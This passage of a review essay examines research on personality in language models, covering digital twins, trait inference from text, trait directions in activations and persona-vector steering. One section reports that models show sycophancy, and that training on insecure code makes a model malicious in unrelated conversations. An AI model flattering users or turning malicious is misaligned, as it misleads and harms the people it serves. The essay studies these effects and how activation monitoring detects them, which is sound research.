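The uniform failure is partly due to the large sample. With about 2,000 people, differences as small as .04 were sometimes significant. Cipriani and colleagues' simulated respondents passed a conventional metric test, but the groups had only about 300 members and the items were chosen with the help of simulated answers. Differences of .19 and .26 are too large to dismiss as a result of sample size.

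Zhang and Ma repeated the study with a 60-item inventory and 702 Americans from COVID-Dynamic, a survey that followed people through the pandemic. Full records and relevant scales again worked best, and written memories of the pandemic worked worst. Every comparison reached partial metric invariance, with loading differences in fewer than half of the items. This apparent improvement may partly reflect the smaller sample, in which small differences are harder to detect, and the items the researchers had to remove first, 14 of the 60 in one comparison. The human answers themselves did not form five clean communities in this sample.

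### Different associations with the same words

Another of their studies suggests a possible source of the different loadings. It used existing collections of free associations, in which people and three language models had given up to three responses to each of the same cue words, including 80 personality words. The researchers linked each cue to its responses and compared the resulting networks.

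The human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. The networks' communities overlapped only partly, though more than chance would produce. The human associations also better predicted independent ratings of how pleasant, arousing or concrete words are. The models may therefore group personality words roughly as people do but connect the words within a group differently.

This explanation is tentative. The three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku) are older than those in the twin studies and were not answering as particular people. Even the human associations matched the Big Five categories only modestly, so free association isn't a very good test of trait structure.

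### Calibrating the answers on human data

A researcher who has real answers from some participants can use them to correct the other participants' twins. Zhang and Ma first tried making each item's simulated answers as spread out as the human ones, but this lowered the item correlations in every case. Adjusting the spread adds no information about which people should have the high answers.

Correcting the twins' answers with a regression worked better. The researchers used 10, 25 or 50% of the participants to estimate how far the twins' answers were off, then subtracted the predicted error for everyone else. A separate correction for each item almost removed the differences in average trait scores but barely changed the item correlations, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's answer to an item cannot change how people rank on it. When the correction also took the twin's original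 answer into account, profile correlations rose, trait scores became more accurate and correlations with other scales moved closer to the human ones. Adding demographics made little further difference.

Calibration is useful for studying averages and relations between traits, but it can't supply information about a person that the prompt lacked or the model didn't use.

### Decisions, dates and writing style

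A twin that answers a personality questionnaire well may still decide differently from the person. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins with rich records from the Twin-2K-500 sample showed 16 well-known biases that the real participants had shown. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, while Gemma, the best model on the Big Five, reproduced only 5.

The twins were often too rational. In a scenario where a vaccine carries a risk, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2 to 9.4% of twins refused it in five of the six models tested. Another task tests whether an arbitrary number shifts people's guesses about how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time, so there was almost no guessing for the number to influence.

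In COVID-Dynamic, accuracy also changed little for most models when the researchers added or removed the survey date and news of the time, or even replaced COVID-19 with an invented pandemic.

Richer records improved the twins' texts about pandemic memories, measured by how close the texts came to themes such as nostalgia and threat. But human texts still contained more names and other specific references than the twins' did, and their length varied more.

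### Inferring traits from posts and diaries

Chatbot users may have written a lot of text, even though most have not taken nineteen personality tests. Early attempts to infer personality from such text had modest results. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook status updates. The inferred traits correlated with self-reports at .29 on average, ranging from .22 to .33.

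Better text seems to improve recovery a good deal. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models rated the Big Five from spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in another, without training on the task. Their ratings agreed with self-reports at least about as well as ratings by other people typically do, and the average across all seven models agreed best. The ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, so they reflected more than people's habits in filling in questionnaires.

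Fine-tuning models on the task can improve such ratings further. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models scored best and models without fine-tuning scored worst, though every method showed some validity.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about Facebook posts in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They asked GPT-4 and three small open models to answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 125 users, and compared the resulting trait scores with the users' own. They also ran the models without any posts. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, the posts reduced its average error for openness from .58 to .50 points, and for agreeableness from .69 to .60. But two of the small models had an average error of only .47 for openness without any posts, because their default answers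 were close to those of a typical user.

Errors also varied widely between users. GPT-4's error for openness was about .2 points for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Longer texts did not reliably reduce the errors.

The study's main baseline, a random draw from the distribution of scores in a large earlier survey, is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw is off by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while always guessing the mean is off by only .80. A model can therefore do much better than the baseline without any information about the user, so the comparison with and without posts is more informative. The study also reports errors instead of correlations, so its results can't be compared directly with the correlation of .29 from Peters and Matz.

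Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models each user's actual trait scores in place of the posts. Only GPT-4 made convincing use of them, mostly for extraversion and neuroticism. The small models had difficulty turning even a known profile into answers, so a failure to detect personality in text cannot fully explain their trouble with posts.

### Why interviews give such weak results

*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest correlations. In its interviews, 518 adults each spoke for about 15 minutes about their daily activities, difficult experiences and how they handle emotions. GPT-4.1 Mini estimated their Big Five traits from the transcripts. Its estimates correlated .25 with self-reported conscientiousness, .13 with agreeableness and less than .07 with the other three traits, for an average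 of .10. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

Fine-tuned models and regressions on embeddings reached correlations of at most .26. The regressions were tested on a fifth of the sample, or about 104 people. With a sample that small, correlations between about -.19 and .19 are compatible with no relation, and every result from the embeddings falls within that range. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 similar interviews and also found limited ability to infer personality.

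The fair comparison is with Liu and colleagues' individual-level correlations of .37 to .44, not their R² of .92. The gap is still large, and there are several plausible reasons for it.

Most importantly, twenty questionnaire answers directly state what someone is usually like. A firefighter's account of a stressful call depends heavily on what happened that day, so a model has to infer how much of it reflects the person. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extraversion is especially hard to detect because the transcripts contain only one speaker. Streams of thought and repeated diaries may work better because people choose more of the content themselves, or because several days give a better picture than one conversation.

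Questionnaires also share sources of error, such as a bad mood or a habit of choosing extreme answers. Liu and colleagues' models could benefit from these shared errors, but an interview doesn't contain the same answering habits.

The interview study also measured each trait with only two items, so the target scores were crude. But random error in those scores can't explain most of the gap. Even if their reliability were as low as .50, Spearman's correction would raise the average correlation only from .10 to .14.

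The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model from 2025, while Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging seven models. In Zhang and Ma's study, newer models achieved average trait correlations of .13 to .22 from demographics alone. The samples and questionnaires differ, but 15 minutes of speech is unlikely to contain less information about personality than a list of facts such as age and income. The interview results are therefore better evidence about this method than about how much personality a conversation reveals.

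In the table below, "individual" means correlations or errors for particular people, and "structure" means agreement between whole patterns.

| Study | Input | Target | Level of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Twenty Big Five answers | Nine other questionnaires | Individual | Average *r* of .37–.44 |
| Liu and colleagues | Twenty Big Five answers | Correlations of traits with target scores | Structure | R² of .92 (Gemini) |
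| Zhang and Ma | Demographics | Big Five scores | Individual | Average *r* of .13–.22 |
| Zhang and Ma | Demographics, decision tasks and relevant scales | Big Five scores | Individual | Average *r* of .60–.68 |
| Zhang and Ma | Demographics, decision tasks and relevant scales | Correlations of traits with other scales | Structure | *r* of .97–.98 |
| Zhang and Ma | All seven inputs | Network of 44 items | Structure | Five communities fully matched in 15 of 28 comparisons, loadings in none |
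| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought, video diaries | Big Five scores | Individual | Comparable to or better than agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook status updates | Big Five scores | Individual | Average *r* of .29 |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Facebook posts | Big Five scores | Individual | GPT-4's error for openness .50 with posts, .58 without |
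| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews of about 15 minutes | Big Five scores | Individual | Average *r* of .10 (GPT-4.1 Mini) |

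## Comparing 385 trait directions inside a model with human impressions

Digital twins and trait estimates from diaries or interviews test what a model writes and reveal little about how it represents traits internally. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, therefore extracted trait directions for 385 rating scales from a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They found that the directions relate to one another much as the same traits do in people's impressions of fictional characters. The match is strong and holds up well under most of their checks, but whether it reflects knowledge of people, knowledge of stories or just the meanings of words is less clear.

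### Seventy-seven million ratings of fictional characters

The human data come from an online quiz run by the Open Source Psychometrics Project. Volunteers say which films, series and books they know, then rate characters from those works on 100-point scales such as cowardly–brave. Each volunteer rates only about 20 random pairings of character and scale, but 3.4 million volunteers had contributed 77.4 million ratings by November 2023.

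Geng and colleagues removed the 0.1% of volunteers who rushed, rated too little or hardly moved the slider. They also removed scales about age, looks or occupation, and scales on which too few characters scored near the ends. That left 2,000 characters and 414 scales. They averaged each character's ratings on each scale, typically from 26 volunteers, and then correlated these averages across characters for every pair of scales.

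The resulting table is almost perfectly reproducible. When Geng and colleagues randomly split the volunteers in half 100 times and built a table from each half, the two tables agreed at .998 on average.

### From acted scenes to trait directions

The model side of the comparison required examples of behaviour at both ends of each scale. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten everyday situations in which people at opposite ends, such as a joyful and a miserable person, would act differently. GPT-4.1 mini checked that the situations did not mention either trait or make one response the obvious choice.

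Qwen then generated responses to each situation while playing a character known for the trait. One prompt began "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues used the five characters with the most extreme human ratings and collected three responses per character in each of 10 situations, for a total of 150. GPT-4.1 mini scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those that clearly expressed the intended trait (below 30 at one end, above 70 at the other). Four people judged a sample of 100 responses. Among those that had passed the filter, the majority judgment matched the intended trait in 79% of cases and the opposite trait in 6%.

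For each response that passed, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations at layer 20 into a vector of 3,584 numbers. The trait direction is the average vector for one end of the scale minus the average vector for the other. Because Qwen faced the same situations at both ends, the subtraction cancels much of what is specific to a situation.

Of the 414 scales, 385 had enough valid situations and usable responses. Geng and colleagues correlated the directions for every pair of these scales across the 3,584 numbers, which gives nearly the same values as cosine similarity. They now had two tables for the same 385 traits, one from human ratings and one from activations.

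### The Mantel comparison

The Mantel statistic measures how well two such tables agree. It is the correlation between their matching entries, counting each pair of traits once. The following example uses invented numbers for four traits, which form six pairs.

| Pair of traits | Human correlation | Model correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and cheerful | .6 | .5 |
| Kind and clever | .1 | .0 |
| Kind and careful | .2 | .3 |
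| Cheerful and clever | .0 | .1 |
| Cheerful and careful | −.3 | −.2 |
| Clever and careful | .5 | .4 |

The two columns correlate at .96. An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence, because the six pairs are not independent. For example, a poor direction for kindness would distort the values for three of them.

The permutation test avoids this by shuffling the trait names in the model's table and leaving the rest of the table unchanged. Swapping "cheerful" and "clever" changes the model's value for kind and cheerful to .0 and its value for kind and clever to .5, which lowers the statistic to −.71. Four traits can be ordered in 24 ways. Only the correct order reaches .96 (the next best gives .84), so the probability of reaching .96 by chance is 1/24, or about .04.

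The statistic was .765 for the real tables, across 73,920 trait pairs. For 10,000 shuffled versions, it averaged around zero with a standard deviation of .0037, and none came close to .765. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the agreement between the tables, but this test doesn't show why they agree.

Squaring .765 gives an R² of .59, well below the .92 that Liu and colleagues found for Gemini's simulated correlations. But comparing 385 narrow scales is a much more detailed test than comparing how five broad traits relate to 21 other scores.

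Geng and colleagues also compared the tables one trait at a time, by correlating each trait's row in one table with its row in the other. The median correlation was .80. Empath–psychopath had the highest, at .92, while Coke–Pepsi had .10 and activist–nonpartisan had −.14. The researchers attributed the low correlations to human ratings that carry little reliable information about those traits. That seems right for Coke–Pepsi, but less so for insider–outsider (.01), which has a fairly clear meaning when applied to people in stories.

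### Near-synonyms and ordinary word meaning

Some of the agreement is trivial, since any model that has learned English will give "grumpy" and "bitter" similar directions. Geng and colleagues therefore linked any two scales whose human correlation was at least .8 in absolute value, treated scales connected by a chain of such links as one cluster, and dropped all pairs within a cluster. The statistic fell only to .708.

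This filter removed 15,297 pairs, about a fifth of the total. At least one cluster must have had 81 or more scales to account for that many, so the filter probably removed many pairs linked only through a long chain of other scales. The match clearly doesn't depend on a few obvious synonyms. However, pairs correlated at .7 could remain if no chain connected them, and those also overlap a good deal in meaning.

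A broader worry is that models may arrange all descriptive words this way, not only those for personality. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales like beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. In four Llama and Qwen models, the cosines between the directions for 32 such scales closely followed the correlations between the scales in the survey. People evidently associate softness with beauty even when rating cities and pianos, and models have learned such associations too. Qwen's trait directions may be another example.

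A table of how similar the trait words are in meaning would help show whether that similarity explains the match. By the formula for a partial correlation, the table would have to correlate at √.765 = .87 with both of Geng and colleagues' tables to explain the whole match. SurveyBot3000 reached .84 for whole questionnaire scales, but only after training on real survey answers. The off-the-shelf model it started from reached .50. If trait words behave like questionnaires, similarity in meaning would explain part of the match and leave a substantial part unexplained.

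### Help from famous characters

The character names are a more specific problem. Geng and colleagues chose the characters using the same human ratings that they later compared with the model. Each of the 385 scales used ten characters, but only 877 different characters filled the 3,850 places. If the five kindest characters are also the five gentlest, the directions for kindness and gentleness would come partly from the same five impersonations, and they would be similar even if Qwen did not otherwise associate the two traits. Qwen was also trained on text about these characters, so when it plays Baelish to show cunning, it probably brings in his ambition and patience as well.

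The researchers repeated the extraction twice, once with only the trait in the prompt and once with only the character. The last column compares the three methods on the 220 traits where all three worked.

| Prompt names | Scales with enough usable responses | Match with human table |
|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 63% | .635 |
| Character only | 77% | .707 |
| Character and trait | 96% | .775 |

The correlation of .635 is the most important control in the study because the prompts behind it included no character names or human ratings, so most of the match doesn't depend on them. Character names do help, raising the shared variation from 40% (.635²) to 60% (.775²). Prompts that named only a character did better than prompts that named the trait itself.

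Geng and colleagues named characters in their prompts because Qwen often would not act out harmful traits without them. Given the trait alone, Qwen produced too few usable responses at the harmful end of 18 of 54 morally loaded scales. Adding a character's name reduced that number to zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better acting, and the rest from related traits sharing characters. Choosing characters so that related traits never share one would separate the two effects.

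Directions for the same trait, computed from different pairs of characters, had a median correlation of .60, compared with almost exactly zero for randomly chosen pairs of different traits. This is good evidence that each direction captures more than a single character's quirks. The comparison does not address the overlapping casts, because positive and negative similarities between different traits cancel out in a random sample.

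### The warmth and competence axes

A principal component analysis of the 385 directions found two large components, and each of the others explains less than 10% of the variance. The largest explains 37% and separates precise, knowledgeable and diligent behaviour from vague, ignorant and lazy behaviour. The second explains 22% and separates warm, friendly and forgiving behaviour from cold, unfriendly and vengeful behaviour.

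Psychologists have known a similar pair of dimensions for decades. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues analysed which trait words people judged to go together. They used multidimensional scaling, which places words on a map so that similar ones lie close together. Two main dimensions emerged, according to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, one social and one intellectual, each running from good to bad. Psychologists now usually call them warmth and competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, traces them to two things anyone needs to know about a stranger, whether the stranger means well or ill and whether the stranger can act on that intention.

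Geng and colleagues matched their components to these dimensions by looking at which scales weigh most, so the match is a matter of judgement. An earlier analysis of the same character ratings, which produced six dimensions, supports it. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) use those six dimensions to compare models with fictional characters in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*. The largest is Fool–Hero, and they associate its Hero end with competence and a sense of purpose. The next is Angel–Demon, and they associate its Angel end with restraint and goodwill towards others. The people who rated these characters thus seem to have relied on competence and something like warmth, in the same order as in Qwen.

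Qwen's competence component may also be large because developers train models to be helpful assistants, and we would expect such an assistant to be precise and diligent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 240 traits from three larger models. The leading component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter, and they suspect that it measures how closely a character resembles the trained assistant.

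The two readings are compatible, since a good assistant is a competent one. When Lu and colleagues analysed roles instead of traits, they found nearly the same components in a version of Google's Gemma from before its assistant training. If this holds for traits in Qwen, the component comes from human writing rather than from assistant training. The match with human impressions does not depend on this component. After Geng and colleagues removed it from all 385 directions, the Mantel statistic was still .614, which a single scale from good to bad could not have produced.

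### Why two axes are compatible with five traits

Two components dominate here, which is consistent with Suh and colleagues finding five dimensions in a model's adjective choices and with the Big Five having five traits by definition. A component summarises what several traits have in common, and the traits can remain distinct.

For example, suppose that friendliness correlates .60 with morality, ability correlates .60 with assertiveness, and all other correlations among these four traits are zero. Two components then account for 80% of the variance (1.6 + 1.6 out of 4). But friendliness and morality share only 36% of their variance, so many people would be friendly but not especially moral. These four traits are the facets in a model of social evaluation that Koch, Smith and colleagues tested on 7,972 people, with friendliness and morality in one broad dimension and ability and assertiveness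 in the other. An analyst can report two dimensions or four from the same impressions, depending on how much detail is useful.

Geng and colleagues also report the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variance is effectively spread over. If the components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio equals 5 if five components are equally large and 1 if a single component contains all the variance. In the example with four traits it is 16/5.44 = 2.9, although two components hold most of the variance. For Qwen's trait directions it is 5.2, and it takes 21 components to account for 90% of the variance. This shows that the model distinguishes traits in many ways besides warmth and competence. The ratio is close to five by coincidence and is not evidence of the Big Five.

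The choice of material also matters. Suh and colleagues used adjectives and stories designed around the Big Five, while the character quiz includes hundreds of scales that volunteers found interesting, many of them about how good or capable someone is. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that even directions extracted for the Big Five are correlated for several of the traits, such as agreeableness and openness. Correlated directions can combine into a few large components.

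### Reading personality from a character's own lines

Geng and colleagues built the directions from scenes that Qwen acted out. To test whether the directions also work on other people's writing, the researchers collected Wikiquote quotations for 256 characters, each with at least 300 words of dialogue. None of these characters had been a role in the extraction. Qwen read each character's lines, and the researchers correlated its average activation at layer 20 with each of the 385 directions. They then compared each character's profile of 385 scores with the character's human ratings.

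The correlation between a character's two profiles had a median of .33 over all traits and was positive for 95% of characters. On the 195 traits that matched best in the earlier comparison, the median was .40, and the correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* was .77. Geng and colleagues chose these traits without looking at the Wikiquote results, so the higher figure is valid, but it applies only to the traits that the model represents best. The quotations contain almost no trait words, so Qwen could not simply have relied on someone being called "brave".

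On the 195 traits, the model's scores correlated negatively with human ratings for 18 characters. The researchers attribute all 18 cases to a mismatch between the character's speech and personality, and they give three examples. Little John's blunt lines in the Robin Hood stories read as cold and selfish, while people see him as a warm companion (−.51). Aladdin talks cleverly and scores as studious and disciplined, although people rate him as a goof-off (−.26). Denny Crane, the ageing lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks confidently and scores as focused and precise, although he is absent-minded (−.29). A person who read only these lines might make the same mistakes, since viewers also see what the characters do.

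In all three cases, the model's errors lean towards a cold, serious or disciplined personality. Qwen's activations may give nearly every speaker such a profile. The method would then do well for Corleone and badly for Little John even if their dialogue had little effect on the results. The permutation test cannot exclude this possibility, because it shuffles the traits in the same way for all characters, so one fixed profile that fits the average character would pass. Zhang and Ma's digital twins had high profile correlations for a similar reason.

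Geng and colleagues show eleven further characters, including heroes and villains, with correlations of .50 to .73. This is some evidence against a single profile, which would have difficulty fitting them all. A simple check would be to compare each character's lines with the ratings of the other 255 characters. If the directions detect personality in dialogue, Corleone's lines should match Corleone's ratings better than they match Little John's.

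### Fictional characters as the human standard

Geng and colleagues say that their human table describes shared impressions, not anybody's true personality. To check that the match did not depend on characters with few ratings, they required at least 20 ratings for each character and scale instead of five, and the match barely changed, from .765 to .758. The impressions are therefore a stable standard, but they can still be wrong about how people behave, and the systematic distortion hypothesis also applies to memories of a film.

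Fictional conventions also make traits go together more consistently than they do in real people. Writers can make a villain cruel, vain and treacherous all at once, and audiences expect it. In the character ratings, correlations of .8 or more link at least 81 scales into one cluster, whereas neuroticism and extraversion correlated only −.24 in Topolewska and colleagues' Polish sample. Averaging over many raters also strengthens the character correlations, so fictional conventions are not the only cause. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) uses the same ratings to map gender stereotypes in stories, which further suggests that they reflect how writers portray people.

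A language model learns from novels, scripts and fan discussions, so it has very likely absorbed these conventions. The match is therefore direct evidence that Qwen represents how people talk about characters. To support a claim about real personality, researchers would have to compare the same directions with ratings of real people by those who know them or, better, with records of their behaviour.

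### One small model and no test of use

All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba released in 2024. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this but expect other systems trained on human language to develop the same axes.

Related work makes that plausible. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), Deas and McKeown looked for warmth and competence in three other small models. They had each model write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations as it read the messages back. At the best layers, the classifiers identified high or low warmth with 80–90% accuracy and competence with 75–85%. But they chose these two dimensions in advance, so they could not have found out whether others matter more. Nobody has yet shown that the full pattern among hundreds of traits is the same in today's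 much larger models.

Geng and colleagues also point out that a matching arrangement does not establish that the model uses it, since activations contain a lot of information that may not affect what the model writes next. Deas and McKeown found that the impressions they read from activations predicted how good a model's response would be and how much it would hedge, but a rude or confused message could cause both the impression and the poor response. Only changing the activations and observing the text can show whether the impression itself affects the response.

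An orderly set of trait directions also doesn't guarantee an orderly self-description. Prama and colleagues had 22 models rate themselves on 464 scales from the character quiz, then tested whether each self-rating could be predicted from the others using the correlations in human ratings. Predicted and actual ratings correlated only .30 for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, compared with .87 for GPT-5. Each model rated itself once per scale, so random variation may explain some of the inconsistency. Even so, the low correlation suggests that a small model can represent kindness and cruelty as opposites but make little use of that when rating itself.

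## Reading and steering personality through a model's activations

The 385 trait directions that Geng and colleagues compared with human impressions show that information about personality is decodable, meaning a researcher can read it from a model's activations. The information is causally effective if changing an activation along a direction changes the text that follows, and it is normally used if the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. Information can be decodable without being causally effective, just as a wall thermometer shows the temperature but warming it doesn't affect the boiler. It can also be causally effective without being normally used, like an emergency switch that can affect the boiler but may go untouched for years.

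*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests adding and removing activation directions for a property that is easy to check, the language a model writes in. Adding a direction for a language reliably changed the output language in several model families. Removing it had a strong effect in some settings but didn't completely erase information about the language, so the models probably represent language in other ways too. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a model depends on that one direction.

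### Persona vectors

Many studies of personality build on persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. A persona vector is a trait direction built from two sets of the model's own responses. The researcher tells the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), and has it answer a list of questions. The researcher then tells the model to avoid the trait and has it answer the same questions. Another model usually scores the answers so that the researcher can drop those that don't match the instructions. To build a vector for altruism, for example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair of answers only if one scored at least 50 out of 100 for altruism and the other below 50. As with other trait directions, the vector *v* is the first set's average activation minus the second's.

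To monitor the trait, the researcher projects a new activation *h* onto the vector, which gives its position along that direction:

position = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Suppose again that outgoing texts average (3, 1) and withdrawn texts average (1, 2), so that *v* is (2, −1). Adding half of *v* to the withdrawn average gives (2, 1.5), the midpoint between the two averages, and adding all of *v* gives the outgoing average.

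Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also examined optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

The vectors also predicted how further training would change a model's personality. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Its activations then shift along the "evil" direction, even though nobody has added the vector. Subtracting the vector reduced the malice, which suggests the retrained model was using that direction.

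Some traits are much easier to steer than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They could steer 16 of the 19 general traits, such as optimism and sarcasm, in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. Training can also counteract steering. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that even strong steering had little effect on "self-interested", a trait that conflicts with safety training.

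In both of Zeng and colleagues' models, all nine traits that suit an agent at work, such as resourcefulness, scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering. Steering with the vectors raised these scores by only 2 to 4 points on average. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these traits are part of how the models work by default. The scores support that, but they don't show whether the vectors contribute to this default behavior, since a trait that already scores 95 can't rise by more than 5 points. Subtracting the vectors would be a better test.

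### Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B

Persona vectors contrast a trait with its absence, whereas questionnaires place people on a continuous scale. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for activation directions that track Big Five scores in Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of the one Geng and colleagues studied.

The researchers took 406 fictional characters from the same online quiz that supplied Geng and colleagues' human ratings. Llama answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each character and briefly explained every answer. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others" and explained that he tends to put his own goals first. The researchers used the questionnaire ratings to give each character five trait scores, and used the explanations as a description of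 the character. Llama then answered ten questions in character, based on each description, while the researchers recorded its activations. The questions ranged from ones likely to bring out personality, such as one about a difficult decision, to ones that hardly would, such as "What are the primary colors?"

For each trait and layer, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

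trait score = *w* · *a* + *b* + error,

where *a* is an averaged activation, *b* is a constant and the weights *w* are the trait direction. Researchers often call a set of weights like this, which reads a property from activations, a linear probe.

To test detection, they gave Llama adjectives known to indicate the high or low end of each trait and projected the resulting activations onto the directions. They plotted ROC curves, which show the share of high-end adjectives correctly identified against the share of low-end ones wrongly included as the cut-off moves. The two groups separated cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. This is good evidence that the traits can be decoded from the activations, but the test is fairly easy because the adjective is in the prompt. It is harder to detect personality in dialogue with almost no trait words, as Geng and colleagues tried to do.

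Llama supplied the trait scores, the descriptions and the activations, so the directions show that its judgements are consistent across tasks, not that they are right about the characters. If Llama wrongly treated all villains as disorganised, the mistake would appear in both the scores and the descriptions, and the regression would still fit well. The quiz's human ratings of the same characters could provide an independent check.

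Frising and Balcells tested steering with a forced-choice task. They gave Llama five extraverted statements and five introverted ones and had it choose the five that suited it best. As the steering strength α rose from −0.4 to 0.4, the best version of the extraversion direction moved the choices steadily from one extreme to the other. Beyond that range, Llama produced gibberish. Directions taken from the prompt's last token, rather than averaged over the whole prompt, didn't steer reliably.

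When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the effect disappeared and Llama chose extraverted statements at every value of α. Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, although the researchers judged these by reading them rather than scoring them. Steering along the extraversion direction can therefore change how Llama describes itself in a narrow task, but a few sentences in the prompt can override it.

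### Why a good detector may steer badly

A regression looks for the weights that best predict a trait, and those weights need not point in the direction in which the trait changes the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the relation for the simplest case, a probe that separates two groups:

*w* = Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the groups' average activations, and persona vectors are built by taking this difference. Σ describes how the activations vary within each group.

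Suppose that outgoing texts average 2 higher than withdrawn ones on the first number of an activation and the same on the second. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and they correlate at .8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text. The formula then gives weights proportional to (1, −.8). Subtracting .8 times the second number cancels most of the influence of length, so the gap between the groups grows from 2 standard deviations to 3.3. But adding (1, −.8) to an activation would also lower the second number, which is unrelated to being outgoing.

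Too little data may also have hurt Frising and Balcells' regressions. With ten items per trait, only 41 different scores are possible, so each question yielded at most 41 averaged activations to fit several thousand weights. Many different sets of weights would fit such data perfectly, and they wouldn't all steer equally well.

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) obtained much stronger effects in open-ended text. They tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. They built several kinds of vectors from 1,000 short first-person statements. For some vectors, the model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement described it, and for others it said the statement itself. The table shows how often each kind of vector produced the strongest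 effect, counting ties as wins.

| Vector | Source of the activations | Questionnaire | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of probe | "Yes" and "No" answers | 19–28% each | 0.5–2% each |
| Difference of averages | "Yes" and "No" answers | 29% | 1% |
| Difference of averages | Whole statements | 47% | 90% |

The probes classified new statements perfectly, probably because they only had to tell "Yes" from "No", but they steered badly. Blas and colleagues partly credit the winning method's success to its use of averages instead of a probe, but its use of whole statements seems to have mattered much more. When the difference of averages also came from "Yes" and "No" answers, it did no better than the probes on open-ended questions.

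*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, is also evidence against any general rule that a difference of averages steers best. The difference-of-averages direction separated the cases most clearly, but its steering score was only .16, compared with .53 for an average of several probes.

Blas and colleagues also compared steering with their best vectors to a well-known method of prompting for personality. They scored each method on a scale where 6 means no effect and 10 is perfect. Steering scored higher in 11 of the 14 models, including Qwen3-8B (9.3 to 8.5), but prompting scored higher in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model (9.0 to 7.5). Combining the two beat either one alone in 13 models. However, steering had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best layer and strength for each vector using the same questions they used in the comparison.

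The weak open-ended results in Llama 3.3 70B may therefore come from the method. Frising and Balcells added their direction only at the last word-piece of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues added theirs throughout the answer and found that skipping word-pieces weakened the effect. The answers in the Blas study were also easier to influence because they were short and began with "I would".

Steering one trait also changed the others, but often not as human personality would suggest. Blas and colleagues compared the changes with a model of human personality in which conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness. Only 46% of the relations they could test had the expected direction, and no language model matched all of them. Their measure correlates the changes in two traits as the steering gets stronger, so even a tiny side effect can count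 as a strong relation. Some of the human relations are also weak, such as the one between neuroticism and conscientiousness in Topolewska and colleagues' Polish sample. Still, the result suggests that directions arranged like human impressions of personality may not produce human-like combinations of traits when used for steering.

### Scoring a model between two poles

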